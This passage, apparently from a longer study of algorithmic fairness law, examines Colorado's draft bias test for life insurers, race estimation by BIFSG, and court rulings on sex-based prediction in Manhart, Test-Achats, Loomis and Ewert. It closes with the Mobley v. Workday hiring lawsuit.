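The first two conditions are irrelevant under the actuarial standard. The third takes the cost of claims into account, and how far Colorado departs from that standard depends on how this condition is read. Suppose an insurer's use of credit scores makes Black customers pay 12% more on average, and their claims cost 8% more. On a narrow reading, only the extra 4 points are unlawful, which is the actuarial standard applied to groups. On a broader reading, the word "reasonable" lets a regulator reject some of the 8% too, perhaps because past discrimination helped cause it.

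The reinsurer Gen Re points out in *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance* that the definition leaves open when an outcome becomes disproportionate or exceeds a reasonable correlation. The legislature gave the state's insurance commissioner the job of writing tests for each type of insurance, after holding public meetings and considering insurers' solvency. The Consumer Federation of America (2021), which supported the law, said that insurers "will have to prove" that their pricing does not discriminate unfairly against good drivers.

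### The draft test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance, which the commissioner heads, published a draft test on 27 September 2023 and gave the public until 26 October to comment, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). It covered only race and ethnicity, although the law also protects sex, religion, disability and other traits. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a life insurer that used external data would test its approvals every year as follows:

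1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop unless a difference has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if race made no difference.
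4. Stop unless the gap is at least five percentage points.
5. Fit two more regressions with every external and traditional variable, one without race and one with it.
6. Compare the coefficients, which measure how strongly each variable is associated with approval or denial. Any external variable whose coefficient differs between the two regressions is unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must remedy it.

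A parallel test for prices used the premium per $1,000 of cover. Its second threshold was a premium at least 5% above the average for all policies.

The thresholds in steps 3 and 4 exclude different insurers from further testing. Suppose a small company approves 450 of 500 white applicants (90%) and 41 of 50 Black applicants (82%). Without controls, the logistic regression gives a p-value of about 0.09, so testing stops despite the 8-point gap. A company with the same approval rates and ten times as many applicants would have to continue. At a very large insurer, almost any gap is statistically significant, so the five-point threshold determines whether testing continues.

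Colorado's threshold of five percentage points can be stricter or looser than the ratio of 0.90 that Relman Colfax used for Upstart. The threshold corresponds to a ratio of 0.94 if a life insurer approves 90% of white applicants, and 0.875 if the insurer approves 40%.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Insurers generally have no record of applicants' race, and Colorado's law does not require them to collect it. Even if insurers asked, some applicants would not answer. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, reports that about a third of applicants for health insurance on the federal marketplace leave the questions on race and ethnicity blank.

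The draft therefore required Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. For a person with surname s, first name f and home area g, the probability of belonging to group r is proportional to

P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r).

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One person with that surname has a first name that is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and lives in an area that contains three times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population. The weights are 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 2.4/3.0, or 80%. Multiplying these numbers assumes that names and areas are unrelated among people of the same race, which is doubtful because relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

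Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked the method on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people report their race when they register. They labelled each voter with the most probable race. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported that they were Black. But of the 433,825 voters who had reported that they were Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as white.

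Errors like these would usually shrink the measured gap, because each labelled group includes some members of the other. Among Black and white voters, 77% of those labelled Black were Black, and so were 11% of those labelled white. If the errors were unrelated to approvals, an insurer would measure only about 66% of the true gap. A true gap of 7 points would appear as 4.6, and the insurer would avoid further testing.

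Errors in estimating race can also exaggerate a gap when they depend on where people live. Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average car premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mislabeling mixes the groups, which should have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but with estimated race it rose to $3.42. This is probably because the method tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, so its errors vary with location, as car premiums do. Location may matter less in life insurance, where the errors could distort the gap less or understate it.

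Evidence on loan approvals suggests that the method can understate disparities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a comparison on small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019. A version of the method without first names gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, while estimates of race from images gave 2.3. Neither gap would reach Colorado's five-point threshold, but an error of 0.9 points could decide the outcome for an insurer close to it.

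### Two regressions and no minimum difference

Comparing a variable's coefficient with and without race resembles the statistical check for a proxy. Some invented coefficients show what goes wrong. A positive coefficient here means that the variable raises the odds of denial:

| External variable | Coefficient without race | Coefficient with race | Increase in odds of denial | Result under the draft |
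|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing habits | 0.40 | 0.02 | Falls from 49% to 2% | Unfair |
| Level of education | 0.40 | 0.39 | Falls from 49% to 48% | Unfair |

Adding race to the regression removes nearly all of the first variable's association with denials but hardly changes the second's. The insurer would still have to remedy both, because the draft set no minimum difference. A variable would also fail if its coefficient rose, for example from 0.40 to 0.45.

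The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), the profession's national association, warned the commissioner that adding any variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients. In a logistic regression, adding race can change another variable's coefficient even if that variable has no correlation with race. Suppose the insurer denies 27% of people without a court record and 35% of people with one in one racial group, and 73% and 80% in another. If the groups are equally large and court records are equally common in both, the coefficient for court records is about 0.30 without race in the model and 0.38 with it. These rates are extreme, but a smaller change in the coefficient would also break a rule that allows no change.

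Another fault of the draft test is that its regressions predict the insurer's decision and leave out how long people live. Suppose an insurer sets its price by a fixed formula that adds 40 cents per $1,000 of cover for each step down in credit score. A regression that contains every variable in the formula will find the same 40 cents whether or not it also includes race, however closely credit tracks race, because the formula's variables already explain the whole price. An insurer that applied a strong proxy consistently could therefore pass the variable test, while one whose underwriters made occasional exceptions could fail.

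To find out whether credit predicts deaths or merely stands in for race, the insurer would have to use deaths or claims as the outcome in the regression. It would need the same data to judge the law's third condition, whether a disparity exceeds its reasonable correlation with losses.

### The ruling inside the definitions

Before anyone ran a regression, the draft had already settled which variables could fail. Step 5 includes both traditional and external variables, but step 6 condemns only external ones. The Division placed some closely related facts on opposite sides:

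| | Traditional underwriting factor | External data |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Income, tax and assets that the applicant reports | Credit scores, credit history, home ownership |
| Law | Adult felony convictions with a direct relationship to mortality | Civil judgments, court records |
| Work | Occupations with a direct relationship to mortality | Other occupations, education, professional licences |
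| Health and habits | Medical and family history, prescriptions, driving records | Purchasing habits, social media habits, biometric data |

Income and felony convictions both correlate with race in the United States. The draft protected them in the same way that an analyst protects department choice in the Berkeley case by putting it in the business-necessity set. The legislature had already exempted medical, occupational and behavioural information with a "direct relationship" to the risk of illness or death, unless an insurer combined it with external data in a model. That exemption did not name income or felony convictions, but the Division included both in its list.

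One argument for separating outside data from traditional factors is that applicants know what they wrote on a form and can correct it, while a score sold by a data broker may contain errors they never see. Underwriters also have longer experience with traditional factors. But familiarity is weak evidence that a factor is fair, since underwriters once treated race as routine information.

The first regression makes the imbalance worse because its permitted controls omit income and health history. Differences in blood pressure between racial groups could therefore produce a gap in approvals of more than five points. The insurer would then have to search for a cause, but could attribute the gap only to an external variable. The Academy asked the Division why it had left health history out.

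Gen Re describes an earlier proposal by the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, to class credit scores as external data but exempt a person's bankruptcies, liens and debts if these correlated with mortality. Much of what a credit score measures would then have been exempt from testing. The Academy objected to requiring a "direct" connection between factor and risk, because the word might imply that the factor causes death. It preferred a looser requirement, "a rational explanation" for using a predictor.

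### The counter-draft and the missing rule

The ACLI had already objected to an earlier draft rule on how insurers govern their use of data. Morelli, in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, quotes the ACLI's senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, calling Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive". In 2024 the ACLI drafted its own version of the testing rule. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed that version's flexibility, including a choice of methods for inferring race. The Academy also proposed adding the word "materially" to the provision on finding variables that contribute to unfair discrimination, which would have allowed insurers to disregard trivial contributions.

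The Division held a meeting about this counter-draft on 3 September 2024. Afterwards, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants who argued that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test, because many things outside a model affect them. It also asked for provisions on small samples, since some companies sell few policies in Colorado.

Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI in Insurance Update* that in February 2024 the Division had promised a second draft of its own in the "coming weeks". Eighteen months later, the law firm Debevoise reported no update to the 2023 text in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). The firm also criticised the "significant error rate" of BIFSG and said it was unclear whether the Division still intended to require BIFSG.

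The governance rule has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended it to car insurers and health plans on 15 October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their external data and models, have their boards oversee the system, and submit an annual report signed by an officer. If they cannot confirm that they comply, they must submit a plan to correct this. Debevoise notes that the Division dropped a proposed duty to evaluate external data for bias. Insurers must remedy unfair discrimination that they detect through the Division's testing requirements, but the Division has not yet set those requirements.

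The Colorado Division of Insurance has repeatedly postponed the part of the annual report that describes testing. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division waived this part for life insurers' reports due in December 2024 and December 2025 only, and said later reports should include it. But on 10 June 2026 it reissued the bulletin with no end date for the waiver. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules for each.

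### Who has the power to rule on a category

Colorado's commissioner has clear authority to write a test but has not finished one. Washington State's commissioner, Mike Kreidler, simply banned credit scoring in car, home and renters' insurance, first by an emergency order in 2021 and then by a longer temporary ban in early 2022, but he turned out to lack the authority. He argued that federal relief during the pandemic had kept some missed payments out of credit reports, so the scores no longer measured risk reliably. His argument was partly within the actuarial standard, since he was claiming that an old correlation would fail on new data.

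Insurers and agents sued, and in August 2022 a state judge struck the ban down. Washington's legislature had passed a law two decades earlier that allowed insurers to use credit history within limits. The judge held that Kreidler could not use his general powers over unfair discrimination to prohibit what that law permitted. The judge decided only that the choice belonged to the legislature, which had considered a ban in 2021 and not passed one. The court did not have to decide whether credit scores were fair or a proxy for race.

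In California, voters made the choice. Proposition 103, which they approved in 1988, requires car insurers to base their prices mainly on three factors, in this order of importance:

1. The driver's safety record.
2. The number of miles driven each year.
3. Years of driving experience.

California's insurance commissioner may allow other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Credit history has never been on the commissioner's list, so car insurers cannot use it, however well it predicts losses. Where a driver lives is on the list, but since a rule change in 2006 it has had to count for less than the three main factors. California thus limits how much a contested feature can affect the price, a question that classifying the feature as a reason or a proxy would not settle.

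The legislature can amend Proposition 103 only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes. In 2005 a state appeals court struck down a law that let insurers give a discount to new customers who had been continuously covered by another company, because it did not further those purposes. Voters then rejected similar discounts in 2010 and 2012. These votes give the ruling a democratic basis that Kreidler's ban and an engineer's deletion lacked, but the limits on amendment make a mistake hard to correct.

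### Advance review or enforcement afterwards

California combines its list with advance review. Insurers must get the commissioner's approval before they change their rates, and members of the public can take part in the review, so a driver does not have to discover an unfair factor and sue over it. By contrast, Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest almost eight years after the company stopped using college default rates. Advance review also applies to all competing insurers, so none risks losing the customers who are cheapest to insure by dropping a factor alone.

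Delay is a serious drawback of requiring regulators' approval. Insurers blame slow approvals, among other things, for their retreat from California's home insurance market after years of wildfires. A fixed list of permitted factors can also exclude information that would help the people the list protects. For example, a careful 19-year-old might pay less if an insurer could measure their braking and speed, but California generally lets insurers use tracking devices only to verify mileage.

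Enforcement after the fact can address a particular model's actual effects, including those from combinations of data that no legislator would think to list, but someone has to find those effects first. Colorado law keeps what insurers give the Division confidential and bars its use as evidence in private lawsuits. A rejected applicant therefore could not use an insurer's own test results in court, even if the Division eventually required the tests.

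Colorado's law also allows a mixed approach, in which the Division assesses a data source or model once and insurers may use it if the Division finds no unfair discrimination. This could spare small insurers from testing a vendor's score on only a few dozen applicants. But the same score can produce different gaps among different insurers' customers, so one assessment would not establish its effects at every insurer.

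For a single recognisable factor such as credit history, I think advance review is better, provided that the legislature or voters have clearly authorised it. An approved list is also harder to evade than a ban, because an insurer cannot replace credit scores with purchasing data until someone approves the replacement. For models that combine hundreds of permitted variables, regulators need to keep checking outcomes after approval. Connecticut is moving in that direction with a proposal for ongoing testing, which would also require insurers to have a way of halting unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026).

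## Sex as a predictor before three courts

Insurers' use of credit history is contested because it may stand in for race, but in three court cases about pensions, insurance and criminal sentencing, the contested feature was sex, itself a protected attribute. Women live longer than men on average, and men commit more crimes, so sex helps to predict how long someone will draw a pension and whether an offender will reoffend. But setting different terms for men and women is disparate treatment, which is hard to justify. The US Supreme Court and the European Court of Justice held that a true average difference between the sexes was not a sufficient reason to treat them differently, while the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted accuracy as a legitimate purpose.

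### A pension fund in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees, paid men and women the same monthly pension if they had the same age, salary and length of service. Based on mortality tables and its own records, the department expected women to live a few years longer on average and so collect more payments. It therefore made women contribute 14.84% more each month than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay. Several women and their union sued under Title VII in 1973, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, in 1978.

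Title VII forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of "such individual's" sex. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, read these words as protecting each woman, not just women as a group. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women had paid more throughout their careers and would get nothing extra in return. Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" was an insufficient reason to disadvantage someone it did not fit.

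The department replied that men would otherwise subsidise women. Stevens accepted this, but noted that group insurance always makes some people subsidise others. Figures from around 1950 showed that a married man of 20 could expect to live to 70.9 and a divorced man only to 60.6, yet there was no sign that the department had considered marital status when it set the extra charge. The department also took equal contributions from men and women for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer.

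The subsidy was small for each man because there were five men for every woman. If all employees earned the same, a single rate raising the same total would have increased men's contributions by about 2.5% and cut women's by about 11%.

The department also argued that it was charging for longevity, not sex, and that the law allowed pay differences based on a "factor other than sex". This argument failed because the department had used only sex to calculate the charge. Stevens noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap in lifespans, which would make sex partly a proxy for smoking. He added that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, but that nobody could reasonably read Title VII as letting employers set pay deductions by race.

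Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, joined by William Rehnquist. Burger wrote that an employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but a pension fund cannot find out in advance how long she will live, so relying on group statistics was the most individual treatment available. This is a strong point, and Stevens did not really claim that the department could have predicted better. He answered that Congress had ruled out sex as a basis for such predictions, however accurate they were.

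Five justices agreed that the extra charge was illegal for these reasons, but seven refused to order refunds. They thought pension administrators could reasonably have believed the charge was lawful, and that unexpected debts could harm pension funds across the country. The majority also said employers could set aside equal sums for men and women and let them buy pensions on the open market, where companies still priced by sex. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court limited that exception in a case from Arizona. The state had let its employees choose among several companies, all of which paid women less each month than men who had contributed the same amount. The Court held that this also violated Title VII.

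### Insurance prices in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive prohibited insurers from varying premiums or benefits by sex in contracts made after 21 December 2007. But it let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a "determining factor" in the risk. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether the exemption was valid.

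The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its answer in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It applied the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits sex discrimination and requires equality between men and women in all areas. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, defended the exemption by arguing that men and women might not be in comparable situations, because their risks differ, and that the law need not treat different situations alike.

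The Court replied that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. The purpose of this directive was to introduce unisex premiums, so it was based on the premise that men and women were comparable. The legislature could have phased in the change, but an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. The Court declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

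That reasoning is narrower than the reasoning in Manhart. The Court of Justice of the European Union mainly held the legislature to a goal it had chosen itself. The judgment contains no figures on deaths, accidents or premiums, and it does not explain why the Council was wrong to think that different risks put men and women in different situations. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had gone further, arguing that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for habits and working conditions that affect risk more directly.

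The Court did not ask what insurers would use once they could no longer use sex. Suppose men cost a car insurer €600 a year on average and women €400. If 90% of builders are men and 90% of dental nurses are women, builders will cost €580 on average and dental nurses €420, even if neither job affects driving. An insurer that replaces sex with occupation can thus keep €160 of the €200 difference. A female builder then pays a price based mostly on men's accidents.

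The directive also prohibits indirect discrimination, which limits this kind of substitution. Insurers may still use a factor that correlates with sex if it indicates risk in its own right, as the size of a car's engine does. Occupation is harder to classify because it may partly reflect when and how much someone drives.

British evidence suggests that some substitution took place. The economist Stephen McDonald compared car insurance quotes for different occupations before and after the ban. Among young drivers, whose risks differ most by sex, quotes for male-dominated occupations rose relative to those for female-dominated ones. British men have also continued to pay more for car insurance than women on average, but this is weaker evidence because men tend to drive further and in more powerful cars, which insurers may take into account.

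### The COMPAS score in Wisconsin

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis was the driver. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe to predict reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

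Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because COMPAS takes sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the constitutional right to due process, which it had held in 2010 to include a right not to be sentenced on the basis of sex. It still ruled against him, reasoning that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that including sex makes the tool more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. The court also found that Loomis had not proved that the trial judge actually relied on sex.

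The opinion relies on the parties' apparent agreement that men reoffend more, and on academic articles, but gives no reoffending rates for men and women. The figures it reports are for COMPAS as a whole. Various studies had put the tool's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. No one had completed a study of how well it worked in Wisconsin.

The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include scores must warn judges that Northpointe keeps its weights secret, that COMPAS makes predictions about groups, not individuals, and that some studies suggest racial disparities. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said he would have imposed it without COMPAS. But the judge had cited the scores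 when ruling out probation. Rosenberg (2015), who wrote the *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* for Loomis, reports that an intermediate court had concluded that the judge relied on them.

### What leaving sex out does to women's scores

The Wisconsin judges were right that removing sex can hurt women. Suppose that 800 men and 200 women have the same criminal record, and that a program labels anyone with at least a 40% chance of reoffending as high risk. These figures are invented:

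| | People | Reoffend | Score with sex | Score without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 400 | 50% | 46% |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 46% |

Without sex, the program gives everyone the overall rate of 460 in 1,000. It overestimates the women's risk by 16 points and underestimates the men's by 4. All 200 women now count as high risk, although 140 of them will not reoffend. The men gain little, because they remain above the high-risk threshold.

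This is a better argument for using sex than the Los Angeles department had. A pension fund can spread the cost of ignoring sex among thousands of people in small sums, but a woman who goes to prison because of an inflated score bears all of the harm herself. But half of the men in the example will not reoffend, and using sex gives them higher scores than women with identical records because of what other men do. Stevens's argument about women who die young applies equally to these men.

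The courts reached different outcomes in large part because they applied different laws. Title VII protects individuals and has no general defence based on cost, and the EU had already committed itself to unisex premiums. Loomis had to prove his case by clear and convincing evidence, and he relied only on due process, not on the Constitution's equal protection clause. The U.S. Supreme Court had used that clause in 1976 to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, despite the state's statistics about young men's drink-driving. The Wisconsin Supreme Court mentioned that case but did not have to decide whether it applied to COMPAS.

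The court also called individualised sentencing a "cornerstone" of Wisconsin's criminal law. It thought a score based on groups could help a judge individualise a sentence if the judge weighed it with other evidence. That reasoning does not explain why a man's sex may raise his risk score when a woman's sex may not raise her pension contribution.

### How COMPAS used sex

The judges approved the use of sex without knowing how COMPAS used it. Loomis contended that COMPAS used sex as one of the factors to predict reoffending. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret, so neither side could show which account was right.

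Using sex as a predictor and ranking people within their own sex can have opposite effects. If sex is a predictor, a man gets a higher score than a woman who gives the same answers. But if COMPAS ranks people within their own sex on its scale of one to ten, a man can get a lower score than a woman with the same raw score. If that raw score is higher than 55% of men's and 85% of women's, he gets a 6 and she gets a 9. On the state's account, Loomis's sex may therefore have lowered his scores.

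The court's argument about accuracy fits only the first method. Ranking within each sex can help a prison service decide which women most need a treatment programme, which is closer to what COMPAS was designed for. But it makes a score of 9 mean something different for a woman than for a man, and a judge who did not know this could overestimate a woman's risk. The weight COMPAS gave to sex could also matter a lot. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted about as well as the whole program.

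"Accuracy" usually means success in predicting another arrest, since nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalysed data on COMPAS and race using causal methods. They concluded that common models made the racial bias in the data worse. They argue that limiting a model's racial disparities need not be a loss, even though it may make the model worse at predicting arrests, because arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to pursue.

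Their article is mainly about race, but the same doubt applies to sex. The 50% and 30% in the table could be rearrest rates, which would arise if 60% of the men and 50% of the women committed new crimes and the police arrested five in six of those men but three in five of those women. The true gap would then be 10 points instead of 20, and a model fitted to arrests would exaggerate it. Policing is unlikely to explain the whole difference between men and women, especially for violent crime, but a court that accepts accuracy as a justification should ask whether the model accurately predicts new crimes or only arrests.

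Cofone and Khern-am-nuai face a version of the same problem, because without reliable data on who commits crimes, they cannot directly confirm that a fairer model predicts crime better. Their argument is most useful against the assumption that any drop in measured accuracy must make the public less safe.

### A duty to check in Canada

Canadian judges asked whether the prison service had checked its risk tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had spent over 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending (Supreme Court of Canada, 2018). Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

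*Ewert v. Canada* concerned validation, which means testing whether a tool's predictions match outcomes in the population where it is used. For example, people with a certain score might have reoffended 60% of the time in the original study. If Indigenous prisoners with that score reoffend only 40% of the time, the tool overstates their risk, even if it never uses race or ancestry as an input.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported that the judges held, by seven votes to two, that the service had failed to do so. They interpreted this duty alongside a provision on respecting differences among prisoners, which Law Times describes as acknowledging systemic discrimination against Indigenous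 people in prison. They rejected Ewert's separate constitutional claims.

According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), the authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. The judges did not have to find that the tools were biased or decide which of their features were proxies. As a remedy, the court declared that the service had broken the law, which in practice left the service to review the tools or stop using them. In Wisconsin, the lack of a local validation study led only to a warning in the report.

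The Los Angeles department accurately estimated women's average lifespan. The objection was to charging individual women based on that average, so validating the estimate would not have settled the dispute. A court that asks only whether a tool works for each group may therefore approve a tool that another court would reject for using sex at all.

### Courts as adjudicators

Judges publish their reasons, so anyone can read why five justices rejected the pension charge and decide whether Burger had the better argument. Manhart also applied to employers across the United States, whereas the Earnest settlement bound one lender. In Ewert's case, appeals changed the result twice. He won at trial, lost in the Federal Court of Appeal, and then regained part of his victory in the Supreme Court (Law360 Canada, *Constitutional Issues*, 2018).

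Litigation can also expose decisions that would otherwise stay hidden. Hill and Wolfe write in *Ewert v. Canada* that only cases like this one let outsiders glimpse how Canadian prisons make such decisions. But a ruling may come too late to help the people who sought it. The women in Los Angeles waited five years and got no refund. The Wisconsin ruling came almost three years after Loomis's sentence.

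Courts also depend on what the parties argue and prove. Loomis brought no equal protection claim, so the judges did not rule on the constitutional argument closest to his complaint about sex. Rosenberg notes that possible racial discrimination was not before the court either. The defence called a psychologist who said COMPAS was unsuitable for deciding whether to imprison someone, while the state called no witnesses. Later readers can easily mistake a ruling on such a limited record for general approval of the tool.

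The judges' technical knowledge was limited too. Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief about the program, but the court refused without explanation. Abrahamson called this a mistake, since the court "needed all the help it could get". In Manhart, the U.S. Supreme Court had received briefs from the Society of Actuaries and from a life insurers' association. But Northpointe had a financial interest in the result, and its brief might not have disclosed the weights. An independent expert who could examine them confidentially would have been more useful.

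Warnings to judges are a poor substitute for that examination. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that human oversight cannot make up for an opaque tool, because a judge who does not know the reasons for a score cannot tell how much weight to give it. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said that the scores reinforced his own assessment, which he had based partly on Loomis's criminal history. But COMPAS also relies largely on criminal history, so some of this apparent confirmation came from counting the same arrests twice.

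Courts are therefore better at deciding whether someone may use a known feature than at finding out how a secret model uses it. The same difficulty arises in the lawsuit against Workday, a hiring-software company. Courts can reduce it by shifting the burden of proof. The Canadian judges required the prison service to show that its tools worked for the people it assessed, so a lack of evidence counted against the service. In Wisconsin, Loomis had to prove the effect of a calculation that Northpointe would not let him see.

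## Résumé screening when no one can name the feature

The judges in Los Angeles, Luxembourg and Wisconsin all knew the disputed feature was sex. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American lawsuit over automated hiring, the plaintiffs cannot say which features lowered their scores. They have suggested several, including where applicants went to college, when they graduated and gaps in their employment. Almost four years after the suit began, no judge has ruled on any of them. Meanwhile, researchers have looked for such features inside language models and have had to decide for themselves which were irrelevant to the job.

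### A vendor as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied through it for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards and got none of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes his allegations in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the contract work he was already doing there.

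Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He alleged that screening tools can infer race from details such as a college or postal code, that Workday's tools had learned from biased data, and that the personality tests some employers required would screen out people with depression.

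Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not cover it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin disagreed. The federal statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who takes no part in the decision when an employer uses it to sort applicants by birth date and discards everyone over 40.

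Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that removes everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The same order dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, but the Supreme Court held in *Feeney* that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. His disparate-impact claims survived because a complaint only has to be plausible, and Lin thought a hundred rejections across many industries made his plausible.

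According to lawsuit figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If the results were independent, about one in 2,700 applicants with that chance each time would be rejected 100 times in a row. But they aren't independent, because the same résumé goes to every employer. Something about Mobley's applications probably led employers or their software to reject him, but the streak doesn't show whether it was his race, his age or a lawful reason.

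### Fifteen thousand applicants over 40

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), it is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. A denial has three elements:

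1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

This definition depends on what the software did with an application, not why, but it is still hard to apply. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and reports a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match. Lin wrote that a "low" match could count as a denial, but told the two sides to work out whether any rating below "strong" did.

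The parties also needed a way to find people over 40, since it was unclear how many employers recorded applicants' ages. Judge Lin suggested using graduation years, which Mobley says Workday's tools can also use as a proxy for age.

### Tests that the plaintiffs may not see

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so Beeler held that attorney–client privilege protected them. Workday had mentioned the testing in a public fact sheet, but she ruled that saying the tests existed did not waive the privilege.

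Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. The customers' contracts let Workday release data under a court order, but she held that this did not give Workday legal control of the data. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs won access to reports on Workday's own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the tools in its hiring.

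Upstart's monitor, by contrast, could retrain the lender's model and search for alternatives, because Upstart had agreed to let it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to have their own lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays privileged. Companies that follow this advice may test more freely, but outsiders will learn less from the tests.

### The rulings and filings of 2026

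By 2026 the suit had three more named plaintiffs and new claims of sex discrimination and violations of California law. On 22 June Lin ruled that California's employment discrimination statute could apply to applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that Workday would be liable under that statute for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

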